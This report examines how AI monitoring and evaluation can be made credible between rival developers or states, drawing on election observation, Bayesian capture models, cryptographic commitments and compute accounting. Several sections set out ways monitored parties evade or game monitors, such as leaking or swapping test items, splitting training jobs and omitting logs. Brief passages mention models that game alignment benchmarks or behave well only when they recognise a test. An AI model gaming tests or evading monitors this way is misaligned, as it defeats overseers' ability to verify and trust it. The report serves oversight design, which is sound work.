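# Making AI monitoring systems credible to mutually distrustful parties

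## AI monitors and the lesson of election observation

An AI monitor is an AI system that observes or tests another system, or an organisation, and reports whether a rule or a claim holds. It might read the logs of a company's computing clusters and report whether anyone there trained a model above an agreed size. It might ask a finished model thousands of test questions and report whether the model will help with a cyberattack. AI evaluators and AI auditors count as monitors. The monitored party is the developer or state whose systems or conduct the monitor checks, and a relying party is anyone who must decide whether to believe the result. Relying parties include the monitored party's rivals, who are usually the hardest to satisfy.

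A party that relies on a monitor can rarely see what the monitor saw, so it has to ask whether the monitor is captured as well as whether it is competent. A captured monitor reports what one side wants regardless of the facts, and even a very capable monitor can be captured.

Using AI for this work is appealing partly because it can be fast and discreet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, calls for continuous automated monitoring of the parts of a system that change fastest. It also suggests that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for a company to hand to human auditors.

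### Who has to believe whom

The most familiar setting involves a developer and the public. Users, insurers, investors and governments want to know whether a company's safety claims are true, but many of the details are legitimately confidential and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of such claims. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system, mostly through its programming interface, and relies heavily on the company's word for the rest. At the highest, which they call "treaty-grade", the auditor verifies continuously, understands the company's hardware and governance as well as its models, and can rule out serious deception. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. That leaves audits at the lower two levels, which may catch mistakes but are less likely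 to catch the fraud that worries a distrustful reader.

Two rival developers distrust each other, so each is both a monitored party and a relying party. Each also has a reason to dislike being careful alone, since audits take money and time that less responsible companies would save by refusing them. There is demand for a solution. According to Amodo's newsletter post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

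Two rival states have the same problem, but no government above them can make either one allow inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a group of countries that cap the size of training runs. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, combines special-purpose hardware in data centres with a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without exposing private data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It adds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

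Diplomacy has moved slightly in this direction. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so a monitor would not yet have anything definite to check.

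### Two developers and a promise

Suppose two rival developers, A and B, agree not to run any large training job without a safety test, and they appoint an AI monitor to read both sides' logs. The logs list which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long, and include the test records. For each job above the agreed size, the monitor looks for a matching test and sends both companies one word, "compliant" or "violation".

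Now B receives the verdict "compliant" for A. B has a big job of its own ready to run, but testing it will take weeks. B can safely wait if A is keeping the deal, but if A is cheating, waiting gives up B's position for nothing.

B may doubt the monitor's report on A even if it thinks the monitor is competent. A may have left jobs out of the logs, or A's engineers may have helped build the monitor. The model that ran may not be the one the two companies agreed on, or it may have interpreted the word "large" in A's favor. A has the same worries about the monitor's reports on B, and also fears that the monitor will leak its logs to a competitor.

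### What election observers do

Election observers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. The government that organises an election often has a candidate in it, and the opposition may expect cheating. Neither side can watch everything, and someone has to convince the losing side that it lost. Three kinds of observer have developed in response.

Party agents observe elections on behalf of their own candidate. *International Election Observation*, a history and guide by Bordewich, Davis-Roberts and Carroll of the Carter Center, describes the agent's mandate as securing fair treatment for that candidate, which includes complaining to polling staff on the spot. Agents aren't expected to be neutral, and they are useful because they have a strong incentive to notice what the other side would like to hide.

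Citizen observers come from non-partisan groups inside the country and look after the voters' interest in an honest count. Thornton's *I'm an 'election observer'*, which draws on decades of training both independent and party observers, calls independent observers "neutral referees" and says that party observers "protect the vote". Citizen groups' strength is their numbers. In the Philippines in 1986, the NAMFREL movement fielded 500,000 volunteers for a snap presidential election and helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos by exposing fraud. Citizen observers typically stay in one polling station from opening to count, which allows a parallel vote tabulation, an independent estimate of the result based on the counts at a random sample of polling stations. They also face greater risks, because they still live under the government they have criticised.

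International missions bring in outsiders who have no vote and, ideally, no stake in the result. They come by invitation and in smaller numbers, and they move between polling stations, typically spending about 30 minutes at each, according to the ACE Project, an online encyclopaedia of elections. They make up for thin coverage on election day by following the campaign and the aftermath for longer than most citizen groups do. Unlike party agents, they may only observe and report. Most proposals for AI monitors resemble these missions in that the monitored party lets in an expert outsider. They also share the missions' main weakness, which is that the party issuing the invitation can try to choose who observes it.

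Governments learned to influence who observed their elections. In the mid-1980s international observers watched fewer than 10% of elections in countries without an established democracy. By 2004 they watched 85%, according to figures cited by Bordewich and colleagues. A good verdict brought aid and standing, and refusing to invite observers looked like an admission of cheating, so even leaders who meant to cheat invited them and then tried to manage who came. In Panama in 1989 the military ruler, Manuel Noriega, wanted to restrict one mission to Jimmy and Rosalynn Carter, Gerald Ford and three staff. Jimmy Carter threatened to stay away unless he could bring a larger, professional team, and the mission went on to denounce the government's falsified results. The opposition also sought out observers for that election, with a coalition of groups hosting 270 from abroad and paying their stipends.

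Zimbabwe's parliamentary election of 2000 showed how observers lose credibility when a government chooses who can observe. Robert Mugabe's government tried to pick groups it thought would be sympathetic, cut the size of some missions and refused accreditation to others. Two American organisations that it had shut out, the National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute, condemned the process outright, as did the European Union, whose delegation the government had restricted. The Commonwealth worried about violence and intimidation but still found a climate for the growth of multiparty democracy. Parliamentarians from the Southern African Development Community hoped for a similar electoral climate in all their member states. The observers' verdicts conflicted, and they largely matched how the government had treated each group. Mugabe tried similar tactics in 2002,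 with less success. The Commonwealth and the southern African parliamentarians were much more critical, and only the Organisation of African Unity praised the vote.

After contested elections in Zimbabwe and elsewhere, the Carter Center, the National Democratic Institute and the United Nations' electoral assistance division began to work out common standards for election observation. Fifteen organisations met in Atlanta in October 2003, and further consultations followed in Johannesburg and Brussels. The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation was launched at the United Nations in New York on 27 October 2005, with 21 or 22 endorsers, depending on the account. By the twentieth anniversary there were 54, according to UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025).

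The Declaration is not legally binding. It differs from earlier handbooks in that its endorsers have met every year since 2006 to review how they are carrying it out. They pledge, among other things, to be open about their methods, to insist on access to every stage of an election and to avoid funding from the government they are observing. According to the text reproduced in ACE Project's *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*, observers' findings are meant to give everyone with an interest in the election, including the competitors, a "factual common point of reference".

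### How far a report should move a doubter

A common point of reference is worth having only if it changes minds, so a report's credibility to a relying party can be defined as how much the report should change that party's estimate of the facts. A monitor's credibility therefore varies by party. The same clean report on A may rightly reassure A's customers and barely change B's estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that A has violated the deal. The monitor reports "compliant" in 95% of cases where A has complied and in 10% of cases where A has not. In 2,000 such cases, A would have violated the deal in 600, and 60 of those would get a "compliant" report. A would have complied in the other 1,400, and 1,330 of those would get one. So 60 of the 1,390 "compliant" reports would be wrong, which means that such a report should lower B's estimate of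 the chance of a violation from 30% to about 4%.

Now suppose B also thinks it 50% likely that the monitor is captured and always reports "compliant". Of the 600 violations, a captured monitor checks 300 and gives them all a clean report, and an honest monitor misses 30 of the rest. Of the 1,400 compliant cases, 700 get a clean report from a captured monitor and 665 from an honest one. So 330 of the 1,695 clean reports are wrong, and a clean report lowers B's estimate of the chance of a violation only to about 19%.

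The general rule is Bayes's theorem:

doubt after a clean report = p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × t)

Here p is the starting doubt, f is the chance of a clean report if A has cheated, and t is the chance of one if A has not. If the monitor has a probability c of being captured, f rises from 0.10 to c + (1 − c) × 0.10, and t rises from 0.95 to c + (1 − c) × 0.95. As c approaches 1, f and t converge and the report stops carrying information. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a monitor that makes mistakes only when captured.

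| Chance that the monitor is captured | Doubt after a clean report, fallible monitor | Doubt after a clean report, flawless monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 25% | 13% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% | 18% |
| 75% | 25% | 24% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

In the 50% row, replacing a decent monitor with a perfect one lowers B only from 19% to 18%. Keeping the decent monitor and cutting the suspected chance of capture to 10% lowers B to 8%. A relying party this suspicious gains very little from better accuracy until someone addresses its suspicion.

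*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models the same structure and defines an institution's credibility as the probability that its report is free of its sponsor's influence. In the paper's main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The firm thinks good and bad times are equally likely, and it will invest heavily only if it becomes at least 75% sure of good times. Suppose the bank is independent with probability two-thirds and its report is fully accurate when it is independent. The firm then always sees good news in good times, and sees it in bad times only in the third of cases where the leader has interfered. Good news therefore leaves the firm exactly 75% sure of good times, which is just enough for it to invest heavily. If the probability of independence is even slightly below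 two-thirds, no report can produce the large investment.

B's decision also has a sharp threshold. If B will keep waiting for its own tests only while its doubt about A stays under 10%, the deal holds up to a suspected capture risk of about one in six and fails above that.

A more encouraging result in the same paper shows that some distrust can push a monitored party towards fuller disclosure. A leader with a fully credible bank prefers to commission a somewhat blurred report, because that is enough to get the firm to invest. If the bank is only two-thirds credible, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to get any large investment, and the firm ends up better off. This result depends on the firm knowing what kind of report the leader commissioned.

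If B's only fear is that A has captured the monitor, a verdict of "violation" should raise B's doubt to about 89%, however likely capture seemed beforehand, because a captured monitor would never have returned that verdict. By the same reasoning, the critical reports on Zimbabwe in 2002 from groups that had been gentle in 2000 deserved more weight than another condemnation from a known critic. A regulator who suspects that B controls the monitor should give a "violation" verdict against A less weight. If there is a 50% chance that the monitor always reports "violation", the verdict should raise the regulator's doubt from 30% to only about 44%.

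One assumption in the calculation makes the monitor look more useful than it is, namely that capture is equally likely whether or not A has cheated. A has more to gain from capturing the monitor if it has cheated. If capture is 80% likely when A has cheated and about 37% likely when it has not, the overall probability of capture is still 50%, but a clean report now lowers B's doubt only slightly, to about 27%.

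B's 50% also reflects several separate suspicions. B may suspect that somebody chose the test after seeing the results, that the monitor read only the logs A selected, that A swapped in a different model, that the model is biased towards A's products, or that A's money has bought a favourable verdict. Election observers have developed practices to address most of these, and AI monitors can adopt similar ones. Each practice addresses only one source of B's remaining doubt.

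### Where elections and AI development differ

Elections are public events, and under the Declaration, host governments admit observers to the whole process without nondisclosure agreements. A training run takes place inside a private data centre, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might by default never learn of large unannounced training runs or of models that a company uses only internally. To protect trade secrets, they propose showing some auditors certain information only on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. Besides checking the jobs it knows about, as an observer checks a known election, the monitor in the example must establish that it has heard about all of A's large jobs.

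Elections also have a timetable. According to Bordewich and colleagues, the core team of a large European mission arrives six to eight weeks before the vote. Missions generally publish a preliminary statement within several days of voting, and most issue a final report within two to three months. AI development has no event like a vote to schedule monitoring around. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies run many versions of their models at once and keep changing the filters, tools and settings around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. An AI monitor that reads logs around the clock suits this pace better than a visiting delegation does, but B then has to keep deciding whether to believe a stream of small reports, with no single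 verdict to settle the matter.

Cryptography offers some help with the secrecy. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that can later prove a file was not changed, without revealing the file when the fingerprint is published. Suppose A wants to fix the contents of today's training log without showing it to B. A joins the log to a long random number and feeds both into a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of characters. A publishes the string and keeps the log and the number secret. If a dispute arises months later, A reveals both, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the new string matches the old one, this is the log A had on the day, because nobody can feasibly find a second input that gives the same string with a sound hash function. Without the random number, B could guess the contents of a simple file. If the file held only the word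 "compliant" or "violation", for example, B could hash both words and see which one matched. A commitment cannot show that the log was accurate to begin with, because the strings will still match if A leaves a job out before computing the hash.

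## Publishing the method before the results

Among other things, B suspected that somebody chose the test after seeing the results. Election observers face the same charge, and they try to prevent it by announcing what they will do before anyone votes.

### What observers disclose, and when

Under article 21 of the Declaration of Principles, as reproduced by ACE Project, the organisation sending a mission gives its observers terms of reference explaining the mission's purpose. Under article 7, the mission also tells the public about its presence in the country, members, mandate and length of stay. In article 18, the endorsers pledge to be open about their methods and the principles by which they judge an election. By polling day, the government and the opposition should both know what standard the mission will apply and roughly how it will gather evidence.

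The details vary, and the endorsers accept in article 19 that more than one method can be credible. On election day, observers usually carry a form with the same questions for every polling station, such as whether it opened on time, whether the ballot box was empty at the start and whether party agents were present. This lets the mission add up the answers and stops an observer from dropping an awkward question at one station. The mission also needs a rule for choosing which stations to visit. Under article 19, it must be large enough to judge the election independently, and stay long enough to cover the periods before, during and after the vote, unless it comments on only part of the process.

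Election observers issue a preliminary statement well before their final report, while people are still deciding whether to accept the result. A mission may therefore commit itself to an analysis that others have had no chance to check. Outside researchers later disputed the statistical analysis that the Organization of American States' observers used to question Bolivia's 2019 vote count.

Article 5 covers missions that examine only one part of an election, such as voter registration or the handling of complaints. These missions must state publicly that their work and conclusions are limited and that they draw no conclusion about the election as a whole. Without that statement, a government could present a favorable finding on registration as an endorsement of the whole election.

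An AI company could do much the same with a narrow evaluation. If an evaluator tests whether a model helps with biological weapons and finds that it does not, the company can advertise the model as "independently tested". An evaluator following article 5 would state in the report that it tested one hazard in one configuration and reached no conclusion about the model's overall safety. In the two-developer example, a monitor that reads the logs of A's main cluster should report "no violation in the logs of this cluster", a much weaker claim than "compliant".

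### Why the order matters

There are many reasonable ways to run the same check. The monitor reading A's logs could measure a job by its number of chips or by its total computation. It could treat two jobs as one if the second continues from the first, or count them separately. It could require a test record to match a training job exactly, or accept a test of a similar model. Someone who can try several of these versions and report only one has a lot of influence over the verdict.

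The size of the problem can be calculated from the earlier figures, in which B starts with a 30% doubt about A and the monitor reports 95% of compliant cases and 10% of violations as clean. Suppose the monitor's operator favours A, runs several versions of the check and publishes a clean result if any version produces one.

| Versions tried | Chance that a violation gets a clean report | B's doubt after a clean report |
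|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 15% |
| 10 | 65% | 22% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% |

With three versions to choose from, B's doubt rises just past 10%, the point at which B stopped waiting in the earlier example. An operator who favours B could also exploit the choice. With ten versions, it could find a "violation" in 40% of cases where A had complied. The table's figures hold only if each version's errors are independent. Real versions of one check would tend to make the same mistakes, so the true effect would be smaller.

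This error doesn't require falsifying any runs. An honest operator can make it unintentionally by adjusting the check until the answer looks sensible. If the operator publishes the method first, B can at least see whether the reported check matches the one announced.

### What an AI monitor has to fix in advance

A general description of an AI monitor, such as "a language model reviewed the logs", leaves nearly all of the method unspecified. The table lists what the operator would need to specify in advance, with example entries for A and B.

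| What the operator publishes | Example for A and B | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model file and settings that will read the logs | A provider updates the model but keeps its name |
| Prompt | The full instructions, including the definition of a "large" job | The operator rewords the definition and a violation becomes a pass |
| Decision threshold | "Violation" if the model puts the chance of an untested large job at 70% or more | The operator moves the line to whichever side of A's score it likes |
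| Sampling rule | Every job above the agreed size and a random 5% of smaller ones | The operator looks only where it expects to find nothing |
| Measured error rates | Results of a trial on cases with known answers | B cannot tell how much a clean report is worth |
| Expiry conditions | The finding lapses after 30 days, or sooner if A adds a cluster | A quotes an old verdict about a system that has since changed |

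The operator should publish the number of trial cases behind each error rate, because a small trial leaves the rate uncertain. If researchers plant 50 violations in trial logs and the monitor misses five, the measured miss rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. B's doubt after a clean report could then be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The operator should also say how it made the trial cases, because planted violations may be much easier to spot than ones that A has worked to hide.

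The expiry conditions belong in the method for a similar reason. Brundage and colleagues want the assumptions behind each audit finding to be stated, and they suggest reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident. If the operator writes the expiry conditions only after a verdict, it can make them as loose as A would like.

Several groups have produced templates for this kind of disclosure. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that evaluators report who they are, what they tested, how they did it, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard written in consultation with 23 experts, covers how companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds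 purpose and context, such as whether a test imitates an ordinary user or a malicious specialist, because a reader needs both to judge whether the test suited the question. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance on automated evaluations, in which a language model often does the grading. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. These documents mostly cover what a report should contain, so an evaluator could fill in every field truthfully after trying ten versions of a test. B would also need proof of when the evaluator settled on the method.

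Some monitoring doesn't fit this approach well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, so outside investigators should mainly generate hypotheses and look for creative ways to test them. That work is hard to plan in advance. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge. A sensible compromise, familiar from clinical trials, is to fix the method in advance for yes-or-no questions and label everything else as exploratory. The promise between A and B is narrow enough to check with a fixed method, but an open-ended inquiry into whether A's models are safe is too broad for one.

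### When the monitored party trains for the test

The main objection to publishing the method is that the monitored party will use it to prepare. Suppose the safety test in the deal consists of 500 requests for dangerous help, and a model passes if it helps with no more than 10 of them. A's model helps with 5% of such requests, so it should fail with about 25. If A gets hold of 400 of the requests and trains the model to refuse exactly those, the expected number falls to about five. The model then passes, but it still helps with 5% of dangerous requests outside the test.

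This can happen without any intent to cheat. Test questions that appear online can end up in the next model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Publishing the questions is also dangerous if they concern weapons or cyberattacks. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's intent and method but would withhold sensitive datasets for both reasons.

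Election observers face the same problem. A government that knows which polling stations they will visit can behave well only at those stations. But observers can explain how they will choose stations without publishing the list, and AI evaluators can likewise explain their method without revealing the specific test cases. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

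Hiding the questions means B has to trust whoever keeps them. The keeper could replace difficult questions with easy ones after seeing how A's model performed. Commitments, the cryptographic fingerprints described earlier, can rule this out. For the test of 500 requests, the procedure would go as follows.

1. The monitor's operator publishes the method: the topics, how it will write the requests, how many there will be, which model will grade the answers and with what prompt, the pass mark, and the number of runs, which is one.
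2. A chooses the model it will submit and publishes a commitment to the model file, so that it cannot retrain the model once the requests start to arrive.
3. The operator joins each request to its own long random number, hashes each pair and publishes the 500 fingerprints in a numbered list. Neither A nor B can work out the requests from the list.
4. The operator runs the test once, then publishes the score and a commitment to the full transcript.
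5. The operator reveals the requests, the random numbers and the transcript. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints, compare them with the list and check that the transcript contains the same requests.

If the requests are too dangerous to publish, an agreed party such as a government institute can do the last step in private. The operator can also open only part of the list. If the operator had swapped 25 of the 500 requests and B picked 50 numbers at random, B would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one swapped request. B has to pick after the run, because an operator who knew the 50 numbers earlier would not swap those requests.

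The 450 unopened requests stay hidden from B and the public. But if the test ran on A's own servers, A could have recorded every request as it came in, so the operator needs a new set for A's next model.

A successful check proves that the operator fixed the requests in the transcript before the run and didn't swap any or drop the ones that A's model failed. A forged transcript could still pass this check. If A and the operator have no common interest, A's own record of the requests and answers would expose the forgery. If they are colluding, someone else has to repeat the test on the model that A committed to.

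The operator could also prepare ten sets of requests, publish ten lists of fingerprints in ten obscure places, run all the tests and open only the set that gave the result it wanted. The fingerprints for that set would match, and B would be back in the bottom half of the first table. To prevent this, both companies agree on one public register, and the operator must open or account for every list it enters there.

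Matching fingerprints don't show that the requests were fair. An operator that favours A could write 500 requests so clumsy that any model would refuse them, or could send A the whole set a month before committing to it. If the operator discloses all the requests afterwards, B can judge how difficult they were. Leaks are harder to detect, but B could add 100 requests of its own and commit to them itself. If A's model helps with 1% of the operator's requests and 6% of B's, either B's are harder or A had seen the operator's. A party that both accept could compare the two sets to find out which.

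A can still train its model for the type of test without seeing any of the requests. This is often fine. For example, if A reads that the test covers requests for help with cyberattacks and teaches its model to refuse such requests in general, the test has served its purpose. The test fails if the model learns to recognise the style of test questions and behaves well only when it sees that style. The best protection is probably to vary the style and draw some requests from realistic use.

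The logs raise a related problem. A knows the size limit because it is part of the deal, so A can split one large job into several that each fall just below the limit. Keeping test items secret doesn't prevent this, so the two companies would need a rule that adds related jobs together. The operator can still keep secret which of the smaller jobs it will inspect closely, and commit in advance to the random number that selects them.

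### What AI evaluators publish now

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the nearest thing to a common standard for outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such evaluators, published it with a checklist in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, founded and chairs the forum. An evaluator using AEF-1 states, among other things, that the company under evaluation had no organisational or financial control over it, and discloses potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks and helped write the standard, says it meets the requirement for sufficient access by testing versions of a model as close as possible to the one the company will release. It also asks for versions without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got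 around them.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the checklist has large gaps. One of its questions is whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Journals commonly ask about the past few years too. Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 does not expressly rule out control by a competitor, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's equity stake. That gap is serious for A and B, because each would want to know whether the other has influence over the monitor.

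In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings, and the extent and terms of their access, and for companies to help them do so.

A large test of such openness came two months later. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

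Readers could see the conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. Under the terms of the work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had argued that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, including details of computing power and training. For that reason, it said, the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

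The redactions are easier to accept because METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

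The published figures depended heavily on the evaluator's assumptions. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An evaluator with an agenda could have picked one assumption and reported that the pace of progress had barely changed, or that it had nearly tripled. METR published the range and said that its own staff disagreed, which partly substitutes for fixing the assumption in advance.

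Another reason to give the assessment some weight is that METR contradicted the company. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same document and calculated from one of its leading indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A monitor captured by Anthropic would have been unlikely to write that. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of rapid progress may please investors even if it worries regulators.

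The assessment also shows the weakness in the AEF-1 checklist. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so a careful reader could too, but not from that line of the checklist.

Evaluators hold back some of their methods even when the monitored party's secrets are not the main obstacle. Cotra, who works at METR, says the organization's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included a methodology appendix but left out the prompts and code. Without them, outsiders could not exactly repeat any part of the analysis that an AI did. Cotra still thinks the report gave readers enough to form their own view, and argues that showing evidence and methods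 makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

Redaction is a bigger problem between rivals than between a company and the public. Anthropic said it withheld the evidence because other developers could use it, but in a deal like the one between A and B, another developer is the party that most needs convincing. A commitment to the unredacted report would help a little, since METR could later show the full text to a regulator or an arbitrator and prove that nobody had altered it since publication. But the rival would still have to rely on METR's account of the text until someone it trusts had read it.

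## Giving every side access

Elections commonly admit partisan watchers alongside neutral ones, so that competitors don't have to take a neutral observer's word for what happened. A party that distrusts both the electoral commission and the foreign observer missions can still believe its own agent, who sat in the polling station all day and watched officials count the ballots.

### What a partisan watcher adds

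Suppose A lets B send its own agent, human or AI, to read A's logs. In the earlier figures, B started with a 30% doubt about A, and a clean report from a monitor that B thought 50% likely to be captured lowered that doubt only to about 19%. The same report from an agent that B chose and fully trusts lowers it to about 4%.

Outsiders can learn from a partisan agent too, if they know which side it favors. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that B's agent would report "violation" whatever it found. If that agent reports "compliant", the regulator's doubt about A should also fall to about 4%, because an agent that always reports "violation" would not have given that answer. But if B's agent reports "violation" and A's agent, which the regulator thinks is equally likely to be biased in A's favor, reports "compliant", the regulator's doubt stays at about 30%, assuming the agents'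 honest mistakes are unrelated. Agreement between opposing agents can therefore settle a question, but the regulator needs a neutral party when they disagree.

In many countries, election officials at each polling station ask the parties' agents to sign the results form, then give each agent a copy. A party that later disputes the total has to explain why its own agent signed. A and B could likewise both sign each month's summary of training jobs and keep copies.

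Partisan watching has drawbacks. Small parties often can't afford an agent at every polling station, and the number of arrangements grows quickly as competitors are added. If 20 developers each wanted an agent at every rival's data centres, they would need 380 arrangements, while a single shared monitor would need 20. B's agent also has a reason to raise false alarms, since each one might delay A. The companies could limit this by requiring every complaint to identify a particular job and the missing test record.

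### What the Declaration asks of a host

Article 12 of the Declaration of Principles, as reproduced by ACE Project, states that organisations should not send an election observation mission unless the host country accepts certain conditions. Observers get unimpeded access to every stage of the election and to all the technology, including the process for certifying voting machines. They can travel anywhere in the country and talk to election officials, legislators, security officials, journalists and all the parties, including those that were disqualified or stayed out of the race. The government may not pick the observers, limit their numbers, interfere with what they publish or punish anyone who gives them information. An organisation can ask for all of this in a signed memorandum before it agrees to come.

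The host also may not make observers sign confidentiality agreements about technology or election processes. An observer who had promised a voting machine's manufacturer silence and then found a flaw could not tell voters what was wrong, and the losing side would have little reason to believe a vague warning or reassurance. Article 12 also bars observers from certifying a technology as acceptable, which makes it harder for a government to present their visit as an endorsement of its machines.

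The next five articles cover the other observers. A mission should seek acceptance from all the major competitors, and article 13 allows it to make this a condition of coming. Under article 14, parties and candidates should be able to monitor every process themselves, including the electronic systems and the transport of ballots, because they have a vested interest. Article 16 recognises a similar right for non-partisan citizen groups. Missions should welcome information from both but evaluate it independently, and should try to consult credible citizen groups before issuing a statement.

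Missions must also assess whether the authorities gave parties and citizen groups access without discrimination. A government that welcomes a foreign delegation but shuts out the opposition's agents should therefore expect the delegation to criticize it. In the two-developer example, the shared monitor could likewise report each time A turned away B's agent.

### What different kinds of access can establish

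AI evaluators have no comparable guarantees. They negotiate access case by case, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and the company decides whom to admit and what to show them. Evaluators can often do little more than send a model questions and read the answers, though some have seen much more. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on internal data, and in 2026 OpenAI gave METR access to the systems that monitor OpenAI's own AI agents.

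The kind of access limits the kind of claim that a monitor can check.

| What the monitor can examine | What it can establish about A | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: the model's answers to test requests | Whether this model helps with the kinds of dangerous request in the test | Other models, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Internals: the model's weights and the activity inside it | Whether A tested the same model that it released, and what the model can do without its safeguards | Whether A has trained a larger model |
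| Training records: job logs, chip inventories and test results | Which recorded jobs ran, how large they were and whether a test took place | Jobs that A left out of the records |
| Staff interviews | Whether the records match what employees saw, and whether there were unrecorded projects | Anything the staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

A and B have made a promise about training jobs, so the monitor can't verify it by testing a finished model's answers. The monitor needs the records and a way to check whether they are complete.

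Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one method they call compute accounting. Inspectors first visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove one unnoticed. The operator keeps a register of what the chips do, and the inspectors check it. The operator then has to show that the time it can't account for is too short for a forbidden job.

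For example, 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the monitor can verify how 6.9 million of those hours were used, 300,000 are unexplained. If a job must take at least a million chip-hours to count as "large", A could not have run one that month on those chips. But it could still spread a large job over four months, using 1.2 million unexplained hours. So the two companies would need to add up the unexplained time over the longest period a hidden job could plausibly take.

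A might also own chips that the inspectors never counted. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, since the supply chain is narrow and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. A group of sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

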